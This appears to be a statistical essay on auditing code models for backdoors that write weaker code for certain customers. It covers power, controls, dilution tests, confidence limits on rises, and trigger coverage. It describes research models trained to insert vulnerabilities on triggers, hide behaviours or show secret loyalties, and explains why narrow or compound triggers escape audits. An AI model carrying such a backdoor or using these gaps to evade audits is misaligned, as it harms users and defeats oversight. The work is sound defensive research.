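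These percentages come without sample sizes for each condition, margins of error or p-values. Booz Allen's technical appendix describes 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 to be scored for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be about 7.5 scored runs for each combination, before any division by task or language. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. With 15 completions per condition, an audit that simply counts vulnerable programs would have a minimum detectable rise of about 49 percentage points from a 19% baseline.

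Booz Allen's score might be more informative than a yes-or-no count, because a program can have several flaws. Suppose the score were the number of flaws, averaging one per program at baseline, and each condition had 15 programs. If flaws occurred independently, a 130% increase would have a p-value of about 0.006, and a 20% increase would have a p-value of about 0.6. So the result for Qwen3-Coder could be real even with few runs. The larger of the other two increases is about the same size as the fall for Claude, and both could easily be chance. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and reports no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

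Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models, tested Qwen3-Coder again in October 2026. It asked a 30-billion-parameter version many times for the same application, a web service that stores users' secrets, changing only the customer (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). Hirundo ran and attacked each application, so the result did not depend on a judge's opinion of the code.

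*Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 70% of 190 applications for a US defence contractor could be hacked, compared with 59% of 190 for a Chinese one. These percentages correspond to 133 and 112 applications, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference. All the applications came from one task, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent, but the result cannot be extended to other tasks.

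The comparison was also one of several that Luria could have reported. The neutral customer, the two contractors and a Hong Kong democracy group form six pairs. Hirundo checked whether any attack on each application succeeded and whether users could read each other's secrets, which makes 12 possible comparisons. The tests in which the prompt asked for secure code bring the total to about 14, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.004.

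Luria's three main results use different comparisons. The first compares the US contractor with the Chinese one, and the second compares it with neutral customers after adding the security instruction. The third is that the Hong Kong group's applications were 28% more likely to leak secrets. The first result would not remain significant after correction for 14 comparisons, and a new sample testing it alone would be more convincing.

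Luria also reports that all three gaps disappeared after Hirundo modified the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Showing that the modification closed a gap requires testing the change in the gap, which is noisier than the gap before or after. If the 11-point gap between the US and Chinese contractors fell to exactly zero, the standard error of the change would be about 7 points and the p-value about 0.11.

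## What can deliberately backdoored models show about an audit's sensitivity?

The power figures for the published tests come from formulas that assume the detector recognises the inserted flaws, the listed contexts would trigger the behaviour, and the analysis handles repeated tasks correctly. An auditor can check all three assumptions together by running the audit on a deliberately backdoored model, which serves as a positive control. If the audit misses a known backdoor, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the other model has none.

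A clean control is a model known to lack the backdoor that goes through the same audit. It is as necessary as a positive control, because an auditor who called every model suspicious would catch every backdoored one.

### Error seeding in software testing

Software testers have used the same idea since the 1970s. In error seeding, one person inserts known errors into a program, and a tester then searches it as usual without knowing which errors were inserted. The share of seeded errors that the tester finds estimates the share of all errors found. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the proposal to H. D. Mills and traces the method to wildlife counts, in which biologists release marked animals and see how many they catch again.

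*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) describes an example in which testers find 31 of 50 seeded errors, or 62%, along with 600 of the program's own errors. If they found the same share of the program's own errors as of the seeded ones, the program originally had about 600/0.62 ≈ 970 errors.

Small counts make such estimates unstable. In an example from the 1977 report, adapted to seeding, a program has 80 errors of its own and 20 seeded ones, and the tester finds 25 in total. If 5 of the 25 are seeded, the estimated total is 25 × 20/5 = 100, which is correct. If 6 are seeded, the estimate falls to 83, and if 4 are, it rises to 125.

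The method also requires seeded errors to be as hard to find as real ones. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* explicitly states this condition for using seeded errors to judge a test. If some real errors are much harder to find, the estimate mostly covers the easy ones and is too low. McConnell therefore advises seeding errors of every severity, from crashes to cosmetic faults.

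An audit of models can use this method to estimate its detection rate, but not the number of backdoors that remain. That second estimate scales up the number of real backdoors found, so an auditor who has found none would get zero, even if the audit caught only one positive control in ten.

### Running a panel of controls

One backdoored model shows that an audit can work. To estimate how often it works, the auditor needs a panel of models and a fixed procedure:

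1. Someone other than the auditor assembles backdoored models that differ in their triggers, flaws and activation rates, together with clean models.
2. That person confirms that each backdoored model inserts flaws when its trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
3. The auditor receives the models in random order, without labels, and runs the audit exactly as planned for real models, with the same tasks, contexts, sample sizes, detector and correction for multiple tests.
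4. The auditor records a verdict on every model before anyone reveals the labels.
5. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the auditor reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones. Each needs a confidence interval.

The second step matters because training a model to misbehave doesn't always succeed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 models from AuditBench, a published collection of models with hidden behaviours, against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of responses to trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference from an ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed, so an audit that found nothing in the other six might have been largely right.

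Blinding was central to TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe 19,264 models trained by the evaluators, about half of them backdoored. Only 194 were large language models, and many of the others classified images. Research teams submitted detection software, and the evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen, so that nobody could intervene by hand. Even so, the detectors easily overfitted to the example models the teams had. An auditor who changes the audit after learning which models were backdoored therefore needs a new panel of models to measure its detection rate.

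TrojAI also had persistent trouble with false alarms. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behaved much like triggers. Similarly, vague prompts make ordinary code models write less secure code. If an audit flags a clean control, it may therefore have found a context that worsens any model's code. The auditor can then check whether that context increases vulnerabilities more in the suspect model than in the clean models.

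The clean models should have had as much additional training as the backdoored ones, but on harmless examples. Otherwise the audit may detect side effects of the training rather than the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a side effect in an early version of the experiment, which trained models to write safe code after one trigger and vulnerable code after another. With neither trigger present, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% or 70% of completions, depending on the base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the training and removed the trigger for safe code.

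Estimating an audit's detection and false-alarm rates precisely requires many models. If an audit catches every backdoored model, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 69% with 10 models, 83% with 20 and 90% with 36. Showing that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes 72 clean models with no alarms. An audit of 120 contexts with a large shared baseline uses about 67,000 completions, so running it on 36 backdoored and 72 clean models would take about 7.2 million. Shuffling the condition labels of stored completions takes much less compute and shows how often chance alone produces an alarm, but it can't reveal contexts that have a real effect on clean models.

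### A model that responds to multi-agent prompts

The closest published positive control for a code audit is Wang and Mannby's model, which inserts vulnerabilities in 96% to 100% of programs for multi-agent settings and in none of those for single-agent settings. Those rates come from 18 tasks that the model had not seen in training, each with checkers written for it.

The analyser Bandit flagged about 67% of the multi-agent programs. It recognised six of the nine types of flaw at medium or high severity, and six-ninths is also 67%, so its misses were probably concentrated in the other three types. An audit that used only tasks from those three would then detect nothing with Bandit, however many completions it collected, even though Bandit's average sensitivity was 67%.

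The wording of the contexts also matters. Wang and Mannby wrote prompts that were full of multi-agent jargon but described a single agent, and the model inserted no vulnerabilities. An auditor who used only such prompts would have missed the backdoor.

With the right context, four completions per condition are enough for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result, and eight would meet the Bonferroni threshold for 120 contexts. Catching this model confirms that the tasks, detector and analysis work together, but it is almost no evidence of whether the audit could detect a rise of 8 points.

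Wang and Mannby also used a language model as a blind auditor. It received 36 unlabelled examples of the backdoored model's output, balanced across conditions, and had to judge whether that model was following a hidden policy and what triggered it. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds, then did the same for the unmodified base model. The table adds exact 95% intervals to their counts.

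| Auditor's answer | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy exists | 10 of 10 (69.2% to 100%) | 9 of 10 (55.5% to 99.7%) |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 (55.5% to 99.7%) | 0 of 10 (0% to 30.8%) |

(These intervals are two-sided. A one-sided 95% limit for zero out of ten would be 26%.)

The auditor suspected almost every model, clean or backdoored, so the difference between 10 and 9 in the first row is no evidence that it could tell them apart. Without the clean control, that row would look like perfect detection. Naming the trigger separated the two models much better, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

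Only someone who already knows the trigger can obtain that second score. In nine of the ten clean runs, the auditor wrongly concluded that there was a hidden policy, and in a real audit its explanation might have sounded as convincing as the correct one. A trigger that the auditor names is best tested on fresh completions. The multi-agent explanation would pass such a test easily, while an explanation based on a chance pattern would usually fail.

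The intervals describe only how consistently this auditor would judge these two models. Running it a thousand times would make them very narrow, but wouldn't show how well it detects backdoored models in general, because the panel contains only one. Even if we count that model as detected, the exact interval for one success out of one is 2.5% to 100%. Wang and Mannby call the result a proof of concept and leave rates for other models and weaker triggers to future work.

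One of the backdoored models responded less reliably. It was trained on only three kinds of multi-agent cue instead of nine. On five new kinds of cue, the broadly trained model inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of trials and the narrowly trained one in 18.5%. Neither did so in single-agent settings. An auditor using Fisher's test would need about 42 completions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 18.5% rate, roughly ten times as many as for a near-certain response. The 18.5% is an average over the five cues, so the model may have responded almost always to one and hardly ever to the others.

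### Results from larger panels

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The trigger produced a fixed insulting sentence in 41 of the backdoored models and vulnerable code in the other six.

The scanner first prompts a model to make it repeat fragments of its training data, which often include the trigger. It then ranks phrases from those fragments by their effect on the model's attention, which governs how strongly each part of the input influences the rest, and on the probabilities of the next words. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the output changes. A sampling audit does only something like the last step, starting from contexts the auditor thought of. The scanner's detection rate therefore can't be used to estimate a sampling audit's, although an auditor with access to the weights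 could add the scanner's candidate phrases to the list of contexts.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response (88%, exact 95% interval 74% to 96%). It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 25%. That uncertainty matters when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models had a backdoor, the scanner would find about 9 of them. It would also flag about 50 clean models if the false-alarm rate were 5%, and nearly 250 if it were 25%.

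For vulnerable code, the scanner detected five of six models, with an interval of 36% to 99.6%. These models wrote vulnerable code in 88% to 92% of completions when the trigger was present, and five of them did so in 10% to 15% without it. (The figure for the sixth, 85.8%, is probably a misprint, because the scanner detected that model under a rule that requires the rate to more than double.)

Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-response score, so the false-alarm rate of the vulnerable-code rule is unknown and could be high. The rule compares 20 prompts with and without each of ten candidates, and reports a backdoor if any candidate more than doubles the vulnerability rate. If a clean model wrote vulnerable code 14% of the time regardless of the candidate, and its completions were independent, at least one candidate would pass by chance in about 40% of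 scans. Using the same prompts throughout makes the comparisons less noisy, so the real rate may be lower, but measuring it would require running the rule on clean models.

The training method may affect detection, though the observed difference is well within chance (p = 0.38). Among the models with a fixed response, the scanner caught 16 of 17 trained by adjusting all the weights and 20 of 24 trained by adjusting only a small added set. The base model may also matter, since the scanner caught all 15 models based on Microsoft's Phi-4 family but only 4 of 6 based on a small Qwen model.

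A detector's success on one panel may not carry over to another. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their models and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported. One of them, ICLScan, caught 4 of the 12 Phi-4-mini models and none of the 6 small Qwen models, even though its prompts contained the exact sentence the backdoor produced.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that training matters. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. None of the behaviours involved writing vulnerable code for particular customers. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they learned it and how they learned not to admit it. A language-model investigator questioned every model 16 times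 with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

The average success rate was 51.3% for the kind of training that was easiest to audit, which taught the behaviour through documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which used example conversations and a stronger method of discouraging admissions. Both averages cover the same 14 behaviours, so the gap can't be due to some behaviours being easier to find than others.

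Results on the easiest models were also misleading about which tools were useful. The best tool on those models had a success rate of 86.6%, but on the hardest models no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training can give false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. Each of these averages covers almost 3,000 runs but only 14 models. If every run on a model had the same outcome, an exact interval around 50% would extend from 23% to 77%.

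One of the 14 behaviours resembles the pattern a sampling audit looks for. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Investigators rarely discovered this through plain conversation. One tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, and the imagined users often said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, investigators found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the four models and 14 of 16 on another. The behaviour was easy to see once they had the right context to compare with others.

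Success rates on AuditBench are hard to compare with the detection rate of an audit that gives one verdict per model, because AuditBench investigators can make ten guesses. Ten guesses make a lucky match more likely, and an investigator who always makes ten will get at least nine wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the underlying model has quirks of its own, so some unplanned findings may be correct.

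### Weaker backdoors and dilution curves

Most positive controls have activation rates near 100%, partly because researchers discard the weak ones. In one TrojAI round with large language models, a backdoored model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in the 12-model test set. Reese and colleagues also describe a test on 12 rejected models whose triggers had all fallen below 95%. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case detection was little better than guessing.

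By contrast, the typical detector lost little accuracy on weak backdoors in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models. Most of those backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the original models had needed at least 0.75. Because the results differ, a detector has to be tested on weak backdoors to find out whether it can detect them.

An auditor can test a sampling audit's sensitivity to weaker backdoors without training more models. The auditor can mix completions from a backdoored model into ordinary ones in known proportions and see when the audit stops detecting a rise in vulnerabilities. Plotting the detection rate against the proportion gives a dilution curve. The mixture is a fair test because a sampling audit examines only completions. If a model inserted the same flaws at random in 10% of its programs, its output would look just like a mixture with 10% backdoored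 completions. The mixture wouldn't be a fair test of detectors that read the weights, since a weak backdoor may change the weights differently from a strong one.

Suppose the detector flags 19% of ordinary completions. If a share d of the completions under one context comes from the backdoored model, and the detector flags a share s of those, the flagged rate is

0.19 × (1 − d) + s × d,

and the rise is d × (s − 0.19). With d = 10% and a detector that catches every inserted flaw, the flagged rate is 27.1%, almost the same as CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet. If the detector catches 67%, as Bandit did for Wang and Mannby, the flagged rate is only 23.8%. The rise shrinks from 8.1 points to 4.8, and the audit needs 1,145 completions per condition instead of 424.

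The next table extends the calculation to other proportions, treating completions as independent. The last two columns give the power of an audit with 414 completions per condition, the size planned to detect a rise of 8.2 points.

| Backdoored share | Completions needed, all flaws caught | Completions needed, 67% caught | Power with 414, all caught | Power with 414, 67% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
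| 50% | 22 | 58 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 117 | 308 | over 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 424 | 1,145 | 79% | 39% |
| 5% | 1,588 | 4,392 | 30% | 14% |
| 2% | 9,501 | about 26,700 | 8% | 5% |

If the detector misses a third of the inserted flaws, the rise in the flag rate shrinks by about 40%, because the backdoored completions replace ordinary ones, 19% of which the detector would have flagged anyway. If it caught only 19% of the inserted flaws, the flag rate would not rise however many completions were backdoored, and if it caught fewer, the backdoor would make the model's code look safer.

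These values are calculated, and a real dilution test checks whether the audit achieves them. A colleague of the auditor collects a large bank of completions from both models for the same tasks. A program then draws a mixture at random, runs the complete analysis and records whether the analysis reports the context. The program repeats this a thousand times for each proportion, so the auditor can compare the observed detection rate with the table. If the audit detects a 10% mixture only 30% of the time when the calculation predicts 79%, the detector may be missing flaws, or the analysis may be handling repeated tasks badly. Because every repetition draws on the same bank, the test needs no new completions, but it can't show how the audit would perform on other tasks or other backdoors.

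The mixture should also match the way the backdoor might behave. Replacing 10% of completions at random imitates a model that occasionally inserts a flaw in any task. A model might instead insert one every time in a tenth of the tasks and never in the rest. The average rise is still 8.1 points, but it now varies across tasks with a standard deviation of about 24 points. With 50 tasks, the minimum detectable rise for coding tasks in general would be at least 9.6 points, even with unlimited completions. Analyzing each task separately would be much more effective, because the flaw rate in five of them would go from about 19% to 100%. Running both kinds of mixture shows which analysis is better at detecting each pattern.

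### Backdoors unlike the controls

As in error seeding, the detection rate for controls applies to real cases only if the controls resemble them. Wang and Mannby chose nine standard flaws, such as a password written directly into the code, because they are easy to recognise. A real backdoor might insert mistakes that depend on how several parts of a project fit together, which a pattern-matching analyser would often miss. If the detector caught 40% of the inserted flaws, an audit would need about 5,700 completions per condition to detect a 10% activation rate.

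The models may also be unrepresentative. Researchers usually make positive controls by briefly training a finished model further. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small and fairly recognisable part of the model, so the resulting behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that developed more gradually. The largest model in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Wang and Mannby's tasks each asked for one short Python function, and their prompts described a multi-agent system without placing the model in one.

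The detection rate also depends on how the panel's builders choose triggers. If they choose them from the auditor's own list of contexts, the rate measures only how well the audit samples and analyses contexts it already includes. If they choose triggers without seeing the list, the rate also reflects how often the auditor thinks of the right context, and it will usually be lower. Both rates are useful, but readers need to know which one a report gives. Even the second depends on which triggers the builders think of, and a real attacker may choose one that neither they nor the auditor would have considered.

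An audit's detection rate needs a description of the backdoored models used to measure it. If an audit catches 18 of 20 such models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%, but that interval applies only to models like those 20. If the auditor also lists the models' triggers, types of flaw, activation rates and training methods, buyers can judge how far the result applies to the model they want to use.

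## What does an audit that finds nothing rule out?

An audit can find no significant rise even when the model is unsafe, either because the audit was too small to detect a real rise or because the trigger never appeared in its prompts. Sampling more completions helps only with the first problem.

### Putting a limit on the rise

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal.

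To find how large a rise the audit rules out at 95% confidence, the auditor adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rise. The result is a one-sided upper confidence limit. In 95% of audits, a limit calculated this way is at least as high as the true rise. The table shows three invented audits with independent completions.

| Completions per condition | Baseline rate | Rate under the context | p-value | Upper limit on the rise |
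|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19% | 20% | 0.80 | 7.5 points |
| 2,000 | 19% | 20% | 0.42 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 19% | 20.5% | 0.008 | 2.4 points |

The first two audits found the same non-significant rise, but only the second rules out a rise of 5 points. The third found a significant rise but also rules out a rise of 5 points. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) describe the same situation in drug trials, where a large trial can show that a new drug is worse than the old one but not unacceptably worse.

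A non-inferiority test uses the upper confidence limit to make a yes-or-no decision. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest rise that would matter, such as 5 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that the context raises the rate by at least that much, and the auditor rejects it if the upper limit is below the margin. A small sample makes this null hypothesis harder to reject, so it no longer helps the model pass the audit.

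Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for planning clinical trials, include a formula for this test. With a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, the number of completions per condition is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (m − r)²,

where m is the margin and r is the true rise, p₁ − p₀. If the true rate is 19% in both conditions and the margin is 5 points, then

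n = 6.18 × 0.3078 / 0.05² ≈ 761.

With 761 completions per condition, the auditor can rule out a 5-point rise if the observed rise is below about 1.7 points. Detecting a 5-point rise with a one-sided test at the same significance level and power takes 834 completions per condition, so ruling out a rise takes about as many completions as detecting it.

The cost depends heavily on the margin and on whether the context is completely harmless.

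| Margin | Completions per condition, no true rise | Completions per condition, true rise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 240 |
| 5 points | 761 | 1,213 |
| 2 points | 4,757 | 19,407 |
| 1 point | 19,030 | impossible |

Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, give a medical example of the same sensitivity. A trial with a 10-point margin needs 337 patients per group if both treatments work for 80% of patients, but 545 if the new one works for 78%. These figures use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, at which the audit would need 966 completions instead of 761.

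*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something practical, such as a service agreement. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support, which for a non-inferiority test is the upper limit. Auditors can always publish that limit, and each buyer can compare it with the rise that would matter to them.

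An equivalence test rules out large changes in both directions. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a rise of 5 points and one against a fall of 5 points, and claims equivalence only if both succeed. If there is no true difference, the auditor needs about 1,054 completions per condition for 80% power. Singh's planning formula uses the same 0.842 as the one-sided formula above. When the true difference is zero, that gives only about a 60% chance that both tests succeed, so Singh's published counts are too low for 80% power.

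An auditor may also want to claim that none of 120 contexts raises the rate by 5 points. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because the auditor makes it only if all 120 non-inferiority tests succeed. But all 120 are unlikely to succeed if each has 80% power. If we treat the tests as independent, each condition needs about 2,540 completions to give the auditor an 80% chance of making the claim when every context is harmless.

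### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies to flagged programs. Dividing it by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives the limit for vulnerable programs. An audit that rules out a rise of 5 points or more in flags rules out a true rise of 6.25 points or more if J is 0.8, but only 18.5 points or more if J is 0.27.

Carelessness can also make a model look safe. Schumi and Wittes describe a trial in which the treatments are mixed up, so half of each group receives the new drug and half the old one. The groups will look alike, and the new drug will probably pass as non-inferior whether or not it works. Similarly, if a bug in the auditor's script removed the context from every prompt, the two conditions would be identical and the audit would probably rule out a rise. Running a deliberately backdoored model through the same script would expose the bug.

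Finally, a limit on the average rise doesn't rule out large changes on a few tasks. If a context raised the vulnerability rate from 19% to 100% on only one of 50 tasks, the average would rise by 1.6 percentage points. Singh found a similar pattern in model compression. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, but in 128 of them the two models answered different questions correctly.

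### Coverage times power

These limits apply only to the contexts that the auditor tested. If a model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger, then

chance of detection = coverage × power.

Coverage is the probability that the trigger is among the tested contexts, and power is the probability that the audit reports the rise if the trigger is among them. Rescue services use the same distinction to plan searches. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) separates the probability that the search area contains the missing object from the probability that searchers detect it if it is there.

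Power already accounts for the detector's sensitivity. An audit with 414 completions per condition and a detector that catches 67% of inserted flaws has 39% power to detect a 10% activation rate. Multiplying that 39% by 67% would count the detector's misses twice.

Suppose an audit has 30% coverage and 80% power, so its chance of detecting a backdoor is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Suppose also that 5% of models like the one under test have a backdoor, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a backdoor, and the audit misses 38 of them. It passes about 902 of the 950 clean models. So 38 of the roughly 940 models that pass, or 4.0%, have a backdoor.

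A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to only about 4%. The 5% is a guess, since nobody knows how common such backdoors are, but the result would be weak evidence whatever the starting point, because it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.76/0.95 = 0.8. A starting probability of 50% would fall to 44%, and one of 1% would fall to 0.8%.

The next table shows how the result depends on coverage and power, starting from 5% each time.

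| Coverage | Power | Chance of detection | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 80% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 1.5% |

With 30% coverage, even unlimited completions would leave the probability at 3.7%. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 99% power instead of 80% takes 966 completions per condition instead of 414, but increases the overall chance of detection only from 24% to 30%. Testing more contexts can help much more, although each new context adds less if the auditor has already tested the most likely ones.

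A clean result also makes it more likely that the trigger, if one exists, is outside the tested contexts. The probability rises from 70% before the audit to 0.70/0.76, or 92%, after it. The next audit should therefore use new contexts instead of repeating the old ones.

### Triggers that never appear

Coverage is hard to increase because there are so many possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a trigger may depend on several turns of conversation, a date, a language or the tools the model may use, and concludes that exhaustive testing is impossible. Combining 200 countries, 50 industries, 20 languages and 12 months gives 2.4 million contexts, so sampling just five completions in each would take 12 million completions. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities.

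Random sampling rarely produces text close to a backdoor's trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to recite Voldemort quotations whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor's subject. That text asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor because it expressed no obsession.

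This experiment tested an assumption behind Microsoft's trigger scanner, that a backdoored model will output parts of its training data when it generates text freely. It didn't audit code or compare contexts, so the 1 in 512 figure doesn't estimate an audit's coverage, and a different backdoor might show up more often. But the result suggests that an auditor can't rely on unguided sampling to find a trigger.

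*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) had more success by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next input. In five of six backdoored models, between 1 and 10 of the 20 starting prompts led to a trigger, but none did in the sixth. However, 80% of the user messages in the training data contained triggers, so the models readily produced them when imitating a user. In the Harry Potter model, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and a real attacker could use a much smaller share.

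A behaviour can be common under the right conditions and still escape an audit. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts when these would benefit one politician. The main models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations. Lamerton and Roger then tried five auditing techniques, such as questioning the model directly, with 30 completions for each technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. None detected the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician it favoured, and even then they succeeded in only 0% to 17% of completions.

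Those techniques were mostly attempts to make a model reveal its loyalty, and none involved comparing the security of code, so a sampling audit might do better or worse. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of conditions and politicians systematically, but they consider a full search impractical. With 100 conditions, 100 politicians and 20 conversations per combination, it would take 200,000 conversations. They recommend testing the most likely combinations first.

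Testing one feature at a time can miss a trigger that needs two. Another model built by Haselhorst and colleagues favoured redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. If an auditor has 100 customers and 100 kinds of software to test, testing each separately takes 200 contexts, while testing every combination of customer and software takes 10,000.

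### Small rises across many programs

A rise too small for an audit to detect can add many vulnerable programs. Suppose a model writes a million programs for the affected customers, and the context raises the vulnerability rate from 19% to 20%. That adds 10,000 vulnerable programs, but an audit with 761 completions per condition would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the rise in a two-sided test. Even if the audit ruled out a rise of 5 points or more, the context could still add almost 50,000 vulnerable programs.

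These 10,000 programs would be few compared with the 190,000 that were vulnerable anyway, but someone who inserted flaws on purpose would know what to look for and might need only one. If a backdoored model inserts a flaw in one of every 1,000 programs, a customer with 2,000 programs has an 86% chance of receiving at least one. Detecting that 0.1-point rise from a baseline of 19% would take about 2.4 million completions per condition. An auditor would need far fewer completions if they knew the exact type of flaw and knew that ordinary models almost never produce it.

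### Sampling, inspecting the model or checking the code

Sampling audits are easiest to justify when a company wants to know whether a model writes worse code for its own customers. The company can take contexts from its own prompts, so coverage of its current use is close to complete. The audit also measures the harm directly and doesn't need the model's weights. The main objection is that the company's prompts may change. A trigger could be a future date or a type of customer that the company does not yet have.

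Inspecting a model's internals might reveal a backdoor without the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books stood out even though they did not activate the backdoor. The method also ranked the "Goblet of Fire" question second among the 512 generated texts. For the backdoor that needed two conditions, prompts related to each condition stood out separately.

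This method needs a clean model for comparison, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also deliberately included a few test topics close to the triggers. A trigger that is a random string has no related topics, so the method is not expected to find it with ordinary prompts. The researchers warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

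Other evidence from model internals is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect separation between prompts with and without a trigger, even for a backdoor designed to evade detectors. But that comparison includes prompts with the trigger, so it is stronger evidence about monitoring a model in use than about finding an unknown trigger beforehand. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors planted during a model's initial training may work through its normal mechanisms, in which case detectors that look for unusual internal activity could miss them.

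Auditors can also combine inspection with sampling. They can look for topics that stand out in the model's internals, then sample code written in the context of those topics to test whether they affect it.

A third option is to check every program before using it. The trigger then no longer matters, and the checks also catch ordinary flaws, which may be far more common than inserted ones. But an attacker can choose flaws that the checker misses, such as cross-site scripting, which the analysers used by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran missed.

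False alarms add to the review work. If 19% of a million programs are vulnerable, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 19,000 vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 81,000 sound ones. Someone has to review those 81,000 along with the 171,000 programs flagged correctly.

Checking programs one by one also can't show whether the model treats some customers worse, but a company that keeps the results can compare how often each customer's programs are flagged. This gives it a much larger sample than most audits could collect, with little extra work. But customers ask for different software, so the company would still need a sampling audit to find out whether the customer's identity caused any difference.
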